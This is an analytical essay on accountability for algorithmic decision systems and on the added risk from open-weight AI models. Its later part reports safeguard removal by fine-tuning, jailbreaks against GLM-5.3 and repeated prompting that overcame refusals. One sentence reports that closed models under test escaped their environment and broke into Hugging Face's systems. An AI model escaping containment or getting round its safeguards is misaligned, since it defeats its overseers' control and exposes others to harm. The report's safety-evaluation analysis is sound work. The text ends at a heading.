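The parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, according to a text by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler reproduced in the AI Incident Database. He discovered that the official who filled in his assessment had answered one question "yes" instead of "no". He could have worked out how the mistake affected his score from a published formula, but the weights were secret, so the board could treat it as a slip that made no difference. Wexler's *Code of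 Silence* credits him with finding a way around the secrecy to show that the error mattered, but the score was still uncorrected when he came before the board again the next year. The board released him that time despite the score.

Wexler also describes Eric Loomis, who may have received a worse score because he was a man. That might have been unconstitutional, but he could not argue this properly while the details of the scoring were secret.

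ProPublica's reporters could test COMPAS scores without the formula by comparing people's scores in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) report in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that the scores correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time, but violent reoffending only 20% of the time. Overall accuracy was similar for white (59%) and black (63%) defendants, but the errors differed. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Among those who did, white defendants were almost twice as likely as black defendants to have been labelled low-risk.

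Northpointe disputed the analysis. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* notes that the company still withheld its calculations. Northpointe defended the score by a different measure, saying that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both sides could be right. In an invented example, 50 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B will face a new charge. The score correctly labels 30 of those 50 people and 24 of those 40 as high-risk. It also wrongly gives that label to 20 of the 50 people in A and 16 of the 60 in B who will not face a new charge.

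| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk labels | 30 + 20 = 50 | 24 + 16 = 40 |
| Share of those labels that are wrong | 20 of 50, or 40% | 16 of 40, or 40% |
| Share of harmless people with a high-risk label | 20 of 50, or 40% | 16 of 60, or 27% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is much more likely to get one. The general relation is

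false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d) × t

If two groups reoffend at different rates, but the same share of high-risk labels is wrong in each group and the same share of future reoffenders gets the label, the groups' false positive rates must differ. Access to the full formula for COMPAS would not have settled which of these measures a court ought to care about.

ProPublica published its data, so others could check its work. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had applied a two-year cutoff properly to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. This error raised the reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changed the accuracy of the scores or the false positive rates on which ProPublica had based its case. But it makes that accuracy less impressive, because at the corrected rate, predicting that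 nobody will reoffend would be right about 64% of the time.

Academics responded to the dispute with dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, but parole boards responded much less. The New York board was still using COMPAS when Fordham Law News, in *Times Union* (2023), reported a law professor's complaint about its lack of transparency. By then, state law required the board to give weight to the risk of reoffending, and a prisoner could sometimes use the score to his advantage. In New York State Board of Parole's *Administrative Appeal Decision* (2021), the appeals unit threw out a refusal of parole to another man, Adolfo Rodriguez, who had argued that the board ignored his COMPAS result or departed from it. ProPublica later reported on a Louisiana law that goes further, handing much of the parole board's power to a risk score called TIGER, which takes no account of a prisoner's efforts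 to reform.

### Rotterdam's model for detecting welfare fraud

Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative journalism organisation, made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries for the models that governments use to score people on benefits. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over a complete model. The city had used it since 2017 to rank some 30,000 people on welfare, and each year it investigated those with the highest scores, about 1,000 people on average. An investigation could involve a check of bank statements or a home visit, where officials reportedly counted toothbrushes.

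The city first released the training code, a list of the model's 315 inputs with their relative importance, its own evaluations, and a handbook for its data scientists. Over the following year it added descriptions of the inputs and the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. But the file behind the charts contained the actual records, without names, and the journalists used them. Feathers (2023) stresses in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are even less forthcoming.

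The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions and built to correct the errors of the trees before it. Nobody can follow 500 trees, so Lighthouse Reports tested the model by changing its inputs. The team made two copies of the records, one listing everyone as a man and the other listing everyone as a woman, and compared how many people in each scored above the threshold for high risk. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above it, and people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When the team gave everyone the characteristics of a struggling migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when it gave everyone the opposite characteristics.

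These tests required only a working copy of the model and some realistic records, but the other documents revealed things that querying the model could not have. The inputs included caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance. The code included a check for bias against particular groups, which the city confirmed it had not used. Age influenced the score more than anything else, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880.

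The city's own evaluation had found the model 50% better than random selection. Investigators found some irregularity, deliberate or not, in about 21% of a random sample, so the model might have raised that rate to about 32%, which would mean that about two out of three people it sent to the investigators had done nothing wrong.

The journalists could not tell whether the higher scores for women matched a real difference in behaviour, because they never got the results of past investigations. The city also retrained the model every year, and the journalists tested only the version used in 2020 and 2021.

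Rotterdam put the model on hold in 2021, and the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Reexamining benefit recipients* gives early 2022 as the end of its use. Lighthouse and the magazine *WIRED* published their findings in March 2023, so their investigation could not have forced the city to suspend the model, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) claims. The city says it gave up the model after internal checks found bias that it could not remove, even after changing the inputs four times. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which carries the Lighthouse and *WIRED* story, attributes the pause to outside auditors, who had found that some of the data risked biased results. The auditors had also found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them, which would have left those people with no reason to ask for its formula.

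The auditors were from the city's Court of Audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam. Their critical report, *Gekleurde technologie* (2021), went before a council committee, and the city executive accepted all its recommendations. The council later asked for a second audit, which was considerably milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI*. This arrangement is close to what Bovens means by a forum, and it was working before any outsider had the model.

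The journalists added public evidence. In reply, the city accepted that the model was biased and that its language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It welcomed lessons from outsiders but declined to give details of the replacement model it was building. None of this undid the investigations that people had already been through.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam officials began work on Smart Check, a model intended to replace caseworkers in deciding which benefit applications to investigate. They chose an explainable boosting machine, so the score was a sum of contributions that a person could read. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city sent them immediately.

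Early in the project, the city consulted people whom the model would assess. The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, heard a detailed presentation in late 2021 and asked questions about it. In March 2022 it called for the project to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data this way was disproportionate. In its own account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city calls the consultation crucial because the developers then removed inputs that might discriminate, such as year of birth. But the council had understood the model and rejected its purpose, and the city carried on because the council could only advise.

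The city then ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results supported four answers to whether the model treated people without Dutch nationality fairly.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
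| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and better on the fourth. As with COMPAS, the groups had different underlying rates. Judging by the table, the experts thought about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. The city chose the second measure because it wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one.

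The model's curves could not have shown this bias directly, because nationality was not one of the 15 inputs and the bias came from inputs correlated with it. Staff found it by comparing outcomes across groups. This method works equally well on a black box, but the tester must know each person's nationality and whether the flag was justified, and only the city had that information.

To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those of people with a non-Western nationality and more to those of Western applicants. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the association the model learned between characteristics common among non-Western applicants and a need for investigation, and the gap almost disappeared on the same test data. Other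 gaps widened, including the one between parents and people without children. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights specialist who advised the city, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, for example.

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better at choosing them. The city, however, claims there were fewer false positives and calls the analysis of bias inconclusive. Outsiders cannot easily judge which account is right. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the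 journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the pilot in November 2023, and the council agreed the following April. According to the Pulitzer Center, he later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with a heavily biased algorithm. Expecting to answer for the model was enough to make him drop it. The city had spent an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte, which had approved the project.

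The job then went back to the caseworkers. In the same tests, the city had found that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. The model got stricter scrutiny than the people it was meant to replace, partly because the developers had set out in advance how they would judge it.

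### Illegal images in LAION-5B

The fourth case involves a public dataset, LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. It lists more than five billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions. Developers trained image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion, on parts of it. Because the list was public, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory could search it for images of child sexual abuse without asking LAION or the developers for access. He compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of known abuse images, so he did not have to look at them, and child-protection specialists confirmed matches. In December 2023 he reported more than a thousand confirmed images.

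LAION withdrew the collection within days. In August 2024 it published a new version without the links that Thiel and several child-protection organisations had identified. This remedy came much faster than anything that followed the COMPAS analysis. Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime almost everywhere, so nobody had to argue about definitions of harm, and LAION could not plausibly have left the links in place. But it could not recall the copies others had downloaded or remove what existing models had learned from the images. Publishing the links had also made the images easier for others to find.

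If a company had trained a generator on the same pictures and kept the list secret, Thiel could not have searched it. LAION's openness exposed it to criticism that a more secretive developer would have escaped.

### Do people catch the errors of a model they can read?

Journalists and auditors look for faults in a model, while a parole officer or loan clerk uses it only as an aid to a decision. Supporters of readable models often assume that these decision-makers will follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online.

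The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up contributions from each apartment's features. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and randomly chose whether to show how much the model added for each input or only its prediction. Everyone saw the same facts about the same apartments, and the two models' predictions were the same in almost every case, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

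In the first experiment, 998 people estimated apartment prices with a model and another 252 did so without one. After ten practice apartments, they priced twelve more. Each time, the people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were chosen to expose a flaw in the model, which added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high.

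- People who saw the two-input model's workings were best at guessing its predictions.
- They followed it no more closely than people with the eight-input black box, although on ordinary apartments most participants would have done better simply to copy the model.
- On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the workings stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not.

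The third result is awkward for supporters of readable models. On the other trap, a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, people with no model made the best estimates and people with a transparent model made the worst. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to the American average, gave similar results.

The other two experiments suggest a cause. In the third, 1,000 participants made their own estimates before they saw any model, and those shown a transparent model then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments had. In the fourth, the disadvantage of transparency almost vanished among participants who saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the displayed numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. Consistent with this, people who saw all eight of the larger model's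 coefficients were the worst at guessing its predictions.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake in the answer, so the result may not carry over to a defence lawyer who has a reason to study a three-rule list. Anyone who stops to think about $350,000 per bathroom can see the problem with it. A busy official, though, may look no more closely than the participants did, and a court that adopts a readable model should not assume that judges will notice its mistakes. Asking judges for their own view of a case before showing them the score might help.

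*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) reports a user study with a more encouraging result on a different task. The researchers trained one model so that simple explanations would fit it closely and compared it with a normally trained one. Using the explanations, participants completed a task in an average of 8.00 steps with the first model and 11.45 with the second, and they said the first model's output changed more as they expected. Good explanations may therefore be more useful to someone like the loan applicant, who wants to know what would change the result, than to an official who has to notice that the result is wrong.

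### Seeing a system and being able to change it

The communication scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people have expected too much of transparency. Someone can see inside a system without understanding it, or understand it without having any power over the people who run it. If those people cannot be shamed or sanctioned, disclosure may change nothing. It can also shift oversight onto individuals, who have to find the information, interpret it and decide what to do. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole arrangement a model belongs to, including staff, rules and past records, instead of only looking inside the model.

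The cases support much of this. New York's parole board kept using COMPAS through years of criticism. Amsterdam's Participation Council received a full explanation but could not stop the project. Both Dutch cities trained their models on the results of earlier investigations, and any prejudice in those results would have carried over into the models, however readable their formulas were.

Public disclosure of a model is not always necessary for accountability, although Pasquale and Bovens both support the usual reply that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient. Without seeing the formula, ProPublica showed how the errors of COMPAS fell on different groups, and Rotterdam's auditors did their work before the city gave its model to journalists. These investigators did need some evidence that the organisation had not selected for them, such as court records or internal documents. Publication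 can provide such evidence. An official body with a right to inspect can also provide it, but outsiders then have to trust that body to look properly. Rodríguez had neither, and he could prove that an input was wrong but could not get the score recalculated.

### Rights to an explanation in European law

Wexler notes that companies have refused to tell defendants and their lawyers how the companies' tools work, even under a court order that would have kept the details confidential. The EU's highest court addressed a similar refusal in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had denied a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. She asked how the agency had reached that rating. The EU's data protection regulation gives people subject to certain automated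 decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The court held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that duty. It might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. This kind of counterfactual explanation suits a customer who wants to know why she was refused.

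Under the judgment, publishing a neural network's weights is also a poor answer to such a request. The explanation has to describe the procedure the company actually applied, so a customer could presumably object to a LIME or SHAP explanation if she could show that it misstates the model.

The court held that a company need not always disclose trade secrets to the customer, but cannot withhold information merely by calling it secret. The company must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much she may see. A member state cannot settle the question in advance with a rule that trade secrets normally prevail. Under such a procedure, someone other than the company could have examined the weights in Rodríguez's case and told him whether the ticked box mattered.

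Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a further right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, in listed fields that include credit scoring and public benefits. A person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the data protection right, which applies only to essentially automated decisions, Article 86 can also apply when an official makes the final choice. The demand goes to the organisation that used the system, such as the lender, and not to the developer.

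Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for those in the listed fields. The amendments do not obviously postpone Article 86 itself. However, the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the EU also postponed the rules for classifying systems, so applicants will probably struggle to rely on it before December 2027.

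Neither right to an explanation obliges the lender to change its decision. The loan applicant would have to use other parts of data protection law to seek that. They entitle her to have the wrongly recorded payment corrected and, if the decision was automated, to contest it before a person.

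## How open weights aid misuse, and how much risk they add

Anyone who downloads a model can work with it without the cooperation of the company behind it. This lets a consumer group inspect a lender's model, but it also lets a fraudster misuse a language model, and most arguments against open weights start from that fact.

### What the developer gives up

Because a closed model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse, ban accounts, and repair or withdraw the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) how release ends this control. Even if download sites remove a model at the developer's request, people who already have it can keep it and pass it on, and nobody has to install a safer version. Limits on who may download the weights are hard to enforce, as Meta found in 2023 with its first LLaMA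 model. People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards, often easily.

Some monitoring can continue after a model's weights are released. The largest open models need more hardware than most people own, so many users rent time on a hosting company's machines. Dedicated hosts know which models they are running, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with them to detect some misuse. Criminals who want privacy would have to get the hardware themselves. Many image generators run on a laptop or even a phone, so hardware is no obstacle to using them privately.

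Closed models have weaknesses too. Users get around their safeguards, and some companies let customers fine-tune them, which can undo part of the safety training. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. But a company that notices misuse of its closed model can still respond.

Developers cannot recall a model once they have released its weights, which makes a mistaken release more harmful. But they cannot recall a harmless model either, so the inability to undo a release does not show that any particular release is a mistake. The damage from a dangerous model also depends on what criminals could already do before its release.

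### Counting only the added harm

Kapoor and colleagues want people to judge a release by its marginal risk, which EleutherAI had used in rough form to defend its own models. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that release open models, including EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Meta. Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps.

1. Name the threat. Say who would do what with the model, and what skills and money they have, because a lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
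2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add harm beyond that level. The comparison can be with web search and older software, or with a closed release of the same model.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added harm, including with the help of the same models.
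6. State the assumptions, and how uncertain they are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals break into small firms through software flaws that the maker has fixed but the firms have not yet patched. With their current tools, they make 1,000 serious attempts a year. Existing defences stop 60% of these, which leaves 400 break-ins. Then a company releases an open model that makes the work easier, and attempts rise to 1,500. If defences still stop 60%, there are 600 break-ins. The release added 200 break-ins, so blaming the model for all 600 would overstate its effect, even though the criminals used it every time.

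Defenders can use the model too. Suppose it helps firms patch sooner, so they stop 72% of attempts. Then 420 of the 1,500 succeed, and the release has added just 20 break-ins. But perhaps the firms could have patched just as quickly with a closed model that criminals found harder to use. In that case, there would have been 280 break-ins without the release, so it added 140.

| Assumption about defence | Break-ins without the release | Break-ins with it | Added by the release |
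|---|---|---|---|
| Firms patch no faster than before | 400 | 600 | 200 |
| Firms patch faster, and need the open model to do so | 400 | 420 | 20 |
| Firms patch faster with a closed model either way | 280 | 420 | 140 |

The added risk therefore depends heavily on whether defenders need open models or could do as well with closed ones. It also depends on the number of attempts. If attempts rose to 2,000 instead of 1,500, the 20 extra break-ins would become 160.

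Kapoor and colleagues used the six steps to assess seven earlier studies of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. They stress that the six are insufficient to show that open models add risk, but not necessarily wrong. In one of them, a 2023 paper, Seger and colleagues described how people might use open models for disinformation, phishing and attacks on critical infrastructure. All of these happen without open models, and Kapoor and colleagues found that the paper gave neither the existing rate of cyberattacks nor evidence of an increase. The criticism is fair, though one can hardly make such measurements for more capable models that do not exist yet.

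Kapoor's group also worked through two cases of its own. It judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and in early 2024 the group knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with an open model. The group stated that this judgement assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and new models would not shift the balance dramatically. It found that open image models added considerable risk of sexual images being made of people without their consent.

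The framework has two limits, which its authors acknowledge. It does not compare a release's benefits with its risks, so it cannot determine whether to publish a model. It also cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and an irreversible decision is most worrying when such dangers are likely.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers had usually tested whether the version they were about to publish refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong version to test, because a determined attacker would alter it first. The team therefore took the role of a hypothetical attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars,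 who could retrain a model like gpt-oss but not build one from scratch.

The researchers applied OpenAI's own best training methods to the larger version, which has about 120 billion parameters. They produced one model that almost never refused a harmful request and did about as well as before on general tests. They then trained others to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They did not release any of these models.

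For comparison, they used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and o3, a closed OpenAI model. They ran o3 without its safeguards to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which it considers a model dangerous enough to need special protection. In biology, a "High" model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

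In OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, but on most of the tests some other open model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. Even the altered version was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the altered model averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. The altered model also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either field.

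Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss malicious training but did not do the same with the other open models. They therefore compared the worst case for gpt-oss with a milder case for its rivals, and its true marginal risk was probably smaller than the comparison suggests. On the other hand, OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold. Most of the biology tests also use harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous ones, and nobody knows exactly how a good score translates into the ability to make a weapon.

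OpenAI's worst-case estimate reflected the training methods and tools available in August 2025. Attackers can apply newer ones to the same weights, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the model if this makes it more dangerous than the tests suggested.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models affects marginal risk, because a release adds less risk when its abilities are already widely available. The gap also gives defenders time to prepare for dangerous abilities that appear first in closed models, before open models have them without enforceable safeguards.

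The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many AI benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a little below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from five months earlier. These scores are estimates, with an interval of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, so the lag between any single pair of models is rough.

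The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test that AISI ran in mid-2026. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, at every level from tasks for technically minded beginners to tasks for specialists.

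The second kind of test was an attack on a simulated network. The best-documented attack has 32 steps and involves about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stops because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results do not show that a model could successfully attack a well-protected company.

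The open models' safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when the testers repeated it a few times. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek, versus about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as a closed model six months older, and about as good at hacking as one four months older. Epoch AI has since measured cyber skills separately, in a data insight listed on its *Open-weight models* page.

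| Measured by | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Leading models | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
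| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates all put the lag at a matter of months, but they differ on whether it is shrinking. AISI found a narrower gap in cyber skills than in 2025, while Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly and its later estimate for cyber skills is at the long end of AISI's range. The true lag may also be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have seen, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also gives a reason to doubt the private results, which is that people who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting services to protect their questions, and those services may run the models badly.

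Small improvements in open-weight models can add up. On Epoch's index, the best open-weight score rose from 145.8 in July 2025 to 151.6 in April 2026, through DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1, in steps of less than two points each. Each developer could have truthfully claimed that its model was barely better than what people could already download. If everyone compares a new model only with the last open one, nobody is accountable for the total increase. Comparing it with a closed release of the same model avoids this problem, and Kapoor's framework allows that comparison.

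### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained it to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. By Z.ai's own measurements, the model beat the leading American models on one test of finding known flaws and came just behind two of them on a test of exploiting flaws.

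The company delayed publishing the weights, first giving selected security firms access and saying it needed about two weeks for checks and stronger safeguards, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. They quote Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release on safety grounds.

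Anthropic then tested the released model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The model refused only 6% of harmful requests after the team altered its weights, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* in Tom's Hardware.

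Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it had considered too dangerous for general release in April. Kumari (2026) gives the main figures in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On ExploitBench, which uses real flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs web pages' code, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while Tom's Hardware reports that Mythos Preview did so in 6%. The open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not take full control in any of the tasks.

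Differences of this size between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance, so the two models performed about equally on these tests. All the tests ran on isolated machines. In another trial, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, which cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

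Epoch's broader measure makes it less certain that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. It places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 launched in August, so those models date from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore be unusually strong at the kind of task in Anthropic's tests and weaker at others. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 is the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but this does not show how it compares with Mythos.

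Tom's Hardware was unimpressed by the finding about safeguards, because people have long shared open models with the safeguards removed, often for legitimate security testing. It added that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed would take enormous computing power, though the smaller version needs less. This is an obstacle for a lone criminal but not for a state agency or a well-funded gang. The $20.40 attack doesn't fully undercut this point, because that price is for Z.ai's own service, where the company could in principle notice what a customer was doing.

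*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat. It cited a joint British and American test in July, in which Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded on an average of 20. On the benchmark's overall score, which also counts partial progress, CAISI gave Kimi K3 32%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But GLM-5.3, which came out weeks later, did manage to run code of its choice, so reassuring results from one open model can quickly become outdated.

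The earlier GLM-5.2 also had poor safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it was given. When a model with such poor safeguards becomes much better at hacking, the user's skill and computing power are the main limits on misuse.

### Harm that people have observed

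These tests measure what a model can do for someone who wants to cause harm. They don't measure how many victims there are, or how many people want to cause harm, are able to, and don't get caught.

The clearest evidence of actual harm concerns sexual images made of people without their consent. People made such images with Photoshop before open models existed, and Kapoor and colleagues cite an automated service on Telegram that had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with earlier methods. But they conclude that open image models made the problem considerably worse. People used these models to make vast numbers of such images in the two years before the paper, which lists several incidents with identifiable victims. Users can adapt a model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the adapted version, others need little skill to use it. A closed image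 service can at least enforce limits on such requests.

This case satisfies the framework better than any other, though the evidence dates from early 2024 and gives "vast numbers" rather than a count. Kapoor and colleagues think technical protections on future models would not help much, because existing models are good enough for abusers and run on ordinary devices. They recommend action against the sites that share the images and the models adapted to make them. They also worry that people could generate so many sexual images of children that the police would struggle to investigate them all.

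Evidence of harm from open language models is much thinner. Wallace and colleagues cite reports of criminals using language models to write phishing messages and attack code, but those reports do not establish that open weights made the difference. In July 2026, closed models that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, takes this as evidence against relying on closed models for safety. The incident does show that keeping weights private is not enough, but it does not show that releasing those models' weights would have been safer.

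The scarcity of documented attacks with open models does not show that such attacks are rare. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their services and publish reports on the misuse they find. Z.ai cannot see what people do with GLM-5.3 on their own machines, and a victim usually cannot tell which model an attacker used. Closed models could therefore appear in more misuse reports even if criminals preferred open ones.

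The only evidence on biological weapons comes from tests. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for an attack, and note that information might not be the main obstacle. The models in those studies are now old. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is more recent, but it measured knowledge and problem-solving, not whether a novice with a laboratory could do more harm.

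### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

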